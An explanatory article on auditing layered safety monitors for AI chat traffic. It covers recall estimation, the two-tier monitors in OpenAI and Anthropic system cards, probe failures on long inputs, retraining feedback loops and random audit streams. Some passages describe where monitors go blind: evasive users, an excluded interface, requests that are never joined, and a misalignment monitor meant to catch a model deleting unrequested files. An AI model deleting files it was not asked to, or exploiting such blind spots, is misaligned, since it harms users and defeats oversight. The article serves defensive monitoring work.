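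Mining with several dissimilar filters captures cases that a single filter would miss. Suppose the team adds a filter that passes 70 percent of overt cases and 60 percent of subtle ones, and that within each kind, its misses are independent of the first filter's. Together, the two filters pass 3,940 overt conversations and 680 subtle ones, so subtle cases now make up 15 percent of the set. B now correctly scores higher than A, 0.85 to 0.84, though the gap is still too small.

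Filters that look interchangeable can disagree a great deal. *ShareChat* (2025) reports substantial differences between what Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged in the same conversations. If the team records which filters found each case, it can also use a check from search-engine evaluation, which is to remove the cases that only one filter found and score that filter again. If the score drops a lot, the benchmark was favouring that filter and would give too low a score to a new filter with equally unusual strengths.

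A team that knows the filter's recall for each kind of harm can also reweight the set. Dividing the number of cases of each kind by the filter's recall for that kind gives

overt: 3,420 / 0.95 = 3,600,

subtle: 180 / 0.20 = 900,

which restores the true mix of 80 to 20. Each subtle case then counts for nearly five overt ones, and the two detectors score 0.80 and 0.84. If the reviewer also recognises some kinds better than others, the team has to divide by its recall for each kind as well.

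The result depends on those recall figures. If the team estimated that the filter caught 40 percent of subtle cases, the weights would give 450 subtle cases instead of 900, and A would come out ahead again. The ranking is right only if that estimate is below about 36 percent. In training, weights can give the 180 subtle cases more influence, but they add no new examples, and a model may memorise the ones it has.

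Reweighting also assumes that the subtle cases in the set resemble the ones the filter lost. The recall of 0.20 is an average over all subtle cases, but a filter with a fixed threshold includes any given conversation with probability 1 or 0. Suppose the filter passes 40 percent of one style of subtle conversation and none of another, and each style makes up half of the 1,000 subtle conversations. Its recall on subtle cases is still 0.20, and the weights still produce 900 subtle cases, but all of them represent the first style. If detector B finds 95 percent of that style and 45 percent of the other, it scores 0.89 on the reweighted set instead of 0.84.

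Reweighting can't correct this, because zero cases multiplied by any weight is still zero. The random slice can help, since about five of its ten harmful conversations would be in the missing style. Without such a slice, the team can only state which records had no chance of selection. ToxicChat's documentation gives the Perspective cutoff, so users can tell which messages nobody read.

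## Running a filter chain as a live monitor

A company that runs a cascade on live traffic searches continuously. In the invented example, suppose 10,000,000 new conversations now arrive every month, 5,000 of them harmful, and the team uses its filter and reviewer to stop harmful answers.

In a one-off search, the team can rank all the records and change the threshold afterwards. A monitor that blocks answers has to decide before the rest of the day's traffic arrives, and often before the answer is complete. A false alarm interrupts a user and takes up the reviewer's time. When the monitor stops an answer halfway, nobody learns how the conversation would have continued.

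A threshold suits only the traffic it was set on, and traffic changes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two systems whose thresholds made each refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, they refused 0.073 and 0.038 percent. People who want to avoid detection can also make the first stage's errors non-random, so recall measured on ordinary conversations may overstate recall on theirs.

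The team will also retrain its filter from time to time, and most of the harmful training examples will be ones the monitor detected.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a monitor for an agent that could browse the web and run programs. A fast classifier first checks whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares it with a list of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it. The system scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final output.

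| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Separate biology from everything else | Separate dangerous biology from other biology |
| Test cases | Resemble production traffic | Chosen to be difficult, some of them past misses |
| Labels | Synthetic | From biology experts |
| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |

OpenAI chose the classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95. For every 100 biology items in the traffic, the classifier sends 96 to the reasoning model and, at its measured precision, also sends about 34 items on other subjects.

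Multiplying the two recalls gives 0.80, but this is not the share of dangerous content that the system catches, because the 0.960 is recall for all biology, and nearly all biology is harmless. In traffic with 100,000 biology messages, 100 of them dangerous, the classifier would miss about 4,000, which could include all or none of the dangerous ones. It probably catches most of the dangerous messages, since a request about a pathogen usually looks like biology, but the published recall isn't enough to confirm this.

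The 0.838 figure may underestimate performance on ordinary dangerous requests, because the test cases were deliberately difficult. Scanning each exchange at several points also gives the system more than one chance to catch a dangerous one.

A topic filter does make topic recall easier to measure. If biology were 2 percent of traffic, a random sample of 20,000 messages would contain about 400 biology messages, enough to estimate recall with a standard error of one percentage point. The team would still need to test separately whether dangerous messages are recognisable as biology.

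OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers, extended to cybersecurity. For its two larger models, OpenAI added topic classifiers that read the model's internal activations, as a probe does. Content goes to the second tier if any classifier flags it. With the older classifiers' thresholds unchanged, this can raise the first tier's recall but not lower it, and the second tier has more content to review.

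The card also gives recall for the whole chain.

| Recall on OpenAI's test set | Prompts | Generated answers | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are presumably higher because a conversation counts as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer. If misses on the two were independent, overall recall would be about 98.7 percent for biology and 94.9 percent for cybersecurity, but the actual miss rates are about four times what independence would predict. In cybersecurity, checking both the prompt and the answer raises recall by less than one percentage point over checking the answer alone.

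Testing the whole chain on one set of cases avoids the multiplication problem. However, OpenAI built this set from difficult production cases, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The 94.8 percent figure therefore applies to that mixture and may not hold for ordinary traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two tiers. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. A new monitor looks for misaligned behaviour by the model itself, such as deleting files the user did not ask it to delete. The monitor can pause or end the conversation, but it reads the model's reasoning and actions while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes.

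The new monitor does not cover every route to the model. OpenAI excludes one of its programming interfaces, Chat Completions, because it says the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. On another interface, some requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each request but cannot join them into one record. It may therefore miss a harm spread across several such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, so some of these details may have changed.

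### Probes as the first stage

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published figures for monitors that use a probe as the first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares three designs.

| Anthropic's design | Relative computation | Traffic sent to the second stage | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One classifier reads everything | 150 | – | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
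| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

The cost formula given earlier explains most of the last step. The small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one, so the two-classifier design costs 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the cost of running the larger one on everything. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing, leaves only the cost of running the larger classifier on the 5.5 percent of traffic that reaches the second stage, or 0.055. The ratio of 0.43 to 0.055 is about 8, which matches the published saving.

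The figures for the probe design come from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the new system scored live traffic without acting on it. The system would have refused fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. That rate includes correct refusals, and none of these figures measures how many harmful exchanges the probe let through.

The second stage's decision also depends partly on the probe, because the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If a team used the final decisions as reference labels for the probe, the probe's own scores would have helped determine those labels. An audit should use the classifier's score alone or, better, a person's judgement. The probe and the classifier do complement each other, since their scores on a test set of about 7,000 exchanges were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

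*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a Google DeepMind design with two thresholds. A probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, and one version of the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These results had wide margins of error.

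In this arrangement, the reviewer never sees the cleared prompts or the prompts that the probe flagged by itself. A team that audits only the cleared prompts will learn about missed harm but not about the probe's false alarms, so it needs a random sample from each group.

The error rate in these tests counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting suits a monitor that acts on its own decisions better than it suits a first-stage filter.

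The researchers also tested the probes on kinds of input that differed from the training data, as live traffic often does. None of the probes in this table were trained on long inputs.

| Classifier | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | Attacks missed, several turns | Ordinary prompts flagged, short | Ordinary prompts flagged, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
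| Probe that learns which tokens to weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Probe that uses the best 10-token stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The four probes perform similarly on short prompts. On long ones, which can run to about a million tokens, two of them miss most of the attacks and another flags most of the harmless prompts. Training the second probe on long inputs cut its miss rate on them to 1.3 percent, but made training 22 times as expensive. A monitor that passed its tests could therefore fail a few months later if a company's users start pasting in whole codebases, and retraining it might be expensive.

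### How retraining on past finds lowers recall

Suppose the team in the invented example retrains its filter every few months on the harmful conversations it has found. Each time, the new version still catches 95 percent of the cases the old one caught, but none of those the old one missed.

| Invented example | Harmful conversations passed per month | True recall | Recall the team reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
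| Original filter | 4,000 | 0.80 | – |
| After one retraining | 3,800 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| After two | 3,610 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| After three | 3,430 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The reported figure stays the same because the team tests each version on cases that the previous version passed. The number of harmful conversations found falls by 14 percent over the three rounds, which the team could mistake for a decline in harm.

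The lost cases are also unlikely to be a random 5 percent. Of the 4,000 harmful conversations that the original filter passes, 200, or 5 percent, are subtle. If those score lowest, one retraining could remove every subtle case and the team would still report a recall of 0.95. As with the missed clusters in active learning, the next round would have no labels for subtle cases to correct the error.

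Retraining usually recovers some missed cases too. If each round recovers a share g of them, then

new recall = 0.95 × old recall + g × (1 − old recall),

and recall settles where the gains equal the losses, at g / (g + 0.05). To stay at 0.80, the team has to recover a fifth of the missed harm at every retraining. If it recovers only a twentieth, recall drifts towards 0.50.

An easy precaution is to keep the original finds as a permanent test set, separate from the training data. Recall on that set would fall to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86 over the three rounds, so the decline would be visible. The set would still provide no information about the 1,000 harmful conversations a month that the original filter missed.

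### Selective labels and predictive policing

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar gap. Judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. Anyone testing a new decision rule therefore has outcomes only for the defendants whom earlier judges released.

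Their partial solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and removes those the new rule ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how often the remaining defendants fail to appear with how often the stricter judge's released defendants do. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases.

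A team running a monitor can create this variation deliberately by using a lower first-stage threshold for a random 1 percent of traffic. In the invented example, lowering the threshold enough to include the high score band from the earlier audit would send the reviewer about 3,000 extra conversations a month, or 1.5 percent more work, and about seven of them would be harmful. These would be useful training examples, but the filter would still discard every harmful conversation in the middle and low bands.

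In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues described a program that sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes, then uses the crimes those patrols discover and record to decide where to send the next ones. They modelled this feedback loop as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. A ball drawn at random decides where the patrol goes, and a crime discovered there adds another ball of that colour. In this model, a neighbourhood with only slightly more crime eventually receives almost all the patrols.

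Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that gives a discovered crime less influence the more often patrols visit the place, much as an audit gives less weight to records that were more likely to be selected. It works only if every neighbourhood gets some patrols. A filter with a fixed threshold never passes a record that scores below it, so the team has to sample some of the discarded records as well as weighting to break the monitor's feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues also found that including crimes reported by residents weakened the policing loop but didn't remove it.

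### A permanent random audit stream

The team can break the loop with a permanent audit that sends the reviewer a small random share of traffic, whatever the filter's score. In the invented example, auditing 10,000 discarded conversations a month would add 5 percent to the reviewer's workload. If the reviewer recognised all the harm and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, people would have about 11 flags to check each month, including one real case.

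An audit stream of this size can detect a collapse in recall but not a slow decline. If the filter broke and discarded all 5,000 harmful conversations, the monthly sample would contain about five of them instead of one. An alarm set to go off at four or more would catch this in about three-quarters of such months, and would go off about once every four years when the filter was working normally. The fall in recall from 0.80 to 0.69 would raise the average number of harmful conversations per sample from 1.0 to 1.6, which the team would not notice for a long time.

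With 100,000 conversations a month, the same fall would raise the average from 10 to 16, and the team could probably detect it within three months. But the reviewer would have 50% more to read.

Sending a small random sample of traffic to the second stage of a low-compute monitor adds little work. Anthropic's probe design already sends 5.5 percent of traffic to that stage, so adding a random 0.1 percent of all traffic would increase the stage's work by about 2 percent.

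The team should test the current filter on each month's sample before adding that sample to the training data. Otherwise, the filter would be tested on conversations it had already learned from. New traffic provides a fresh test sample each month, so the team can train on the earlier ones.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI drew past ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random from users who allow it to use their data for improving models. The new model rewrote the final answer in each conversation, and an automatic grader labelled the new answers. The estimated rate of harassment was 8.6 per 100,000 conversation turns.

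This procedure measures the model's answers, but not how many harmful ones the monitor misses. To audit the monitor, a team would have the grader and then people label the original answers, and check whether the live monitor had flagged each harmful one. Human review is essential when harmful answers are this rare, because a grader false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 could account for the whole harassment estimate.

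### Outside reports

Cases found without the monitor can reveal kinds of harm it misses. For the ChatGPT agent, OpenAI watched social media and other outside sources, and paid researchers who reported certain weaknesses in the agent's biological safeguards. Confirming each report and tracing it through the chain takes staff time, and some reports will be mistaken or impossible to match.

If the monitor flags conversations without blocking them, outside reports can also give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose people outside the company report 40 confirmed cases and the monitor had already flagged 26 of them. Its recall on those cases is 0.65, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 0.8. The estimate applies to all harm only if the reported cases are typical, which is unlikely.

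User reports can't be used to calculate recall for a monitor that blocks harmful answers. Users don't see the blocked answers, so the harmful answers they report are almost all ones the monitor missed. Recall calculated from these reports would be close to zero even if the monitor stopped nearly every harmful answer. The reports can still show what the monitor misses, but the team needs the audit stream to estimate how much.

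### Re-scanning old records

The team can run each new filter over stored conversations that the old one discarded. Suppose last month's 9,800,000 discarded conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and the new filter passes 60,000 conversations, 250 of them harmful. If the filter costs a hundredth as much per conversation as the reviewer, scanning them all costs as much as 98,000 reviews. Reviewing the 60,000 brings the total to the cost of 158,000 reviews, or about 630 for each harmful conversation the filter passes. Sampling the discarded conversations at random would take an average of 9,800 reviews for each harmful one.

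A re-scan can also help the team act against accounts that are still causing harm, and the new cases can be used to train the next filter. However, if the new filter was trained only on cases the old filter found, it may pass very few new cases, and the team could wrongly conclude that little was left to find.

The team should also run the new version of the filter over its confirmed cases to see which ones it would now miss. If the team replaced the filter because of a new kind of harm, this check could reveal that recall for an older kind has dropped.

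Re-scanning requires stored records, so a company that deletes conversations after 30 days can re-scan only the last 30 days. Storing every probe activation would take a lot of space, so a new probe usually requires running the original model over the old text again, which makes the scan take much more compute.

### Alarms on pass rate and scores

A team can track the share of traffic that the filter passes and the distribution of its scores without labelling any data. A sudden change in either may come from a broken data feed, a new product or an update to the chat model. An alarm for such changes costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to investigate each time it goes off.

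Pass rates are a poor guide to missed harm because so few of the passed records are harmful. In the invented example, the filter passes about 6,700 conversations a day, of which 133 are harmful. If it missed every harmful conversation and nothing else changed, the number passed each day would fall by 2 percent. Chance alone produces a change that large, up or down, on about one day in ten, and differences between weekdays and weekends would usually be larger.

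The tests on Gemini show the same weakness. A pass-rate alarm would immediately catch the probe that flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts. The averaging probe's flag rates look harmless, at 1.05 percent of ordinary short prompts and 0.5 percent of ordinary long ones, but it missed nearly every attack in long inputs.

Separate alarms for each language, product and length range help the team spot shifts in small groups that can be too small to notice in the total. With 100 groups checked daily, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 checks would produce about one false alarm a day, so each group needs a stricter limit. When an alarm goes off, the best response is to audit extra random records from the affected group. Adjusting the threshold to restore the old pass rate would stop the alarm without showing whether the filter was losing harmful cases.

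### Privacy and reviewer welfare

Most conversations in an audit stream are harmless (9,999 of every 10,000 in the invented example), and some will include medical details, family problems or confidential work. Having a model read them first reduces the intrusion, because people then read mainly the few it flags. They still have to read some unflagged conversations to find shared misses.

Removing names and other personal details helps, and Google DeepMind did this with the user traffic in its probe tests. But it can also remove the evidence of harm, since a message that reveals a stranger's address may be harmful only because of the address.

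A company may not be allowed to keep some records at all. OpenAI states that its new misalignment monitor respects agreements not to retain certain customers' data, so it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Such a company could run its reviewer on a random conversation immediately and store only the verdict, if its agreements allow that. Nobody could later check the verdict or re-scan the conversation with a better filter.

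The team should report how much traffic the audit cannot reach. Suppose the audit covers 80 percent of traffic, harm is equally common in the rest, and recall in the covered part is 0.80. Overall recall could then be anywhere from 0.64, if the monitor catches none of the harm in the other 20 percent, to 0.84, if it catches all of it. The range could be wider if harm is more common there, for example because people with something to hide are more likely to choose settings that keep their data out of an audit.

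Reading about abuse, violence and suicide can cause lasting distress, so a person can safely review only a limited number of cases. Shorter shifts, rotation to other work, counselling and the right to decline a category make each label more expensive. A second reader improves the labels but doubles the number of people exposed to each case. For the most disturbing material, a team may reasonably accept one reader and a less certain estimate.

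Readers who see long runs of harmless conversations also tend to overlook the rare harmful one. Adding known harmful conversations to the queue keeps readers alert and shows how many they miss, but it exposes them to more harmful material. For graphic content, the team can add milder examples.
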